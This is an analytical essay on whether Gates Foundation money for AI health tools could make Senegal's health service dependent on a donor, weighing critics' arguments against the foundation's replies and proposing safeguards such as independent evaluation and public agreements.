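The Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, a network of farmers' and civil society groups led by Million Belay, has argued for years that AGRA makes African farmers dependent on bought seed and fertiliser. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a farmer can ignore a chatbot without losing anything. A health service is at greater risk of becoming dependent. Once nurses keep their notes in a system that a donor pays for, the ministry can't switch it off without losing records and retraining staff, and the donor has more influence in the next negotiation.

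The sociologist Linsey McGoey argued more broadly in *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015) that large foundations hold public power without answering to the public. Senegalese voters have no say in who runs the Gates Foundation, though they can remove a president whose health policy fails.

Mark Suzman answered this kind of criticism in his annual letter for 2023. He accepted that the foundation's money and contacts gave it influence that many others lack, and said it would keep using that influence to promote solutions that save lives. His answer concedes the critics' main point. Bill Gates's case for the AI pledge starts from a similar concern about power. According to allAfrica, he wrote that those most in need tend to have the least influence over what innovators and investors work on. He was describing markets, but the critics would say the same of philanthropy. The foundation says that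 countries and communities should decide how to manage and protect their data, which would meet part of the objection if its contracts in Senegal put that into effect.

The Senegalese government does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. It generally holds that the country should build its own tools, and it evidently doesn't see the foundation's money as a threat to that. On 9 November, the day the parliamentary committee rejected the health budget, Prime Minister Ahmadou Alhaminou Mouhamed Lô met Salman Ahmed, the foundation's head of policy and advocacy, to discuss strengthening the partnership (Bassene, 2026, *Dakar : le Premier ministre Ahmadou Alhaminou Mouhamed Lô a reçu*).

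Senegal's financial trouble strengthens the critics' argument, because a ministry that has just lost 35 health centres can hardly refuse a free tool, even one it would not have chosen. But the alternative to foundation money in 2027 may well be no money, and patients are better off with a useful tool from a powerful sponsor than with none.

The partners could reduce the problem without giving up the grant. They could give the evaluation money to a body that neither runs the hub nor depends on it, such as a university research centre outside the host institution. The evaluators would register their plan before the roll-out and publish the results whatever they were. The health ministry should be able to reject any tool without losing the rest of the grant. The full agreement between the government and the foundation should be public, so people can see what Senegal has promised in return.
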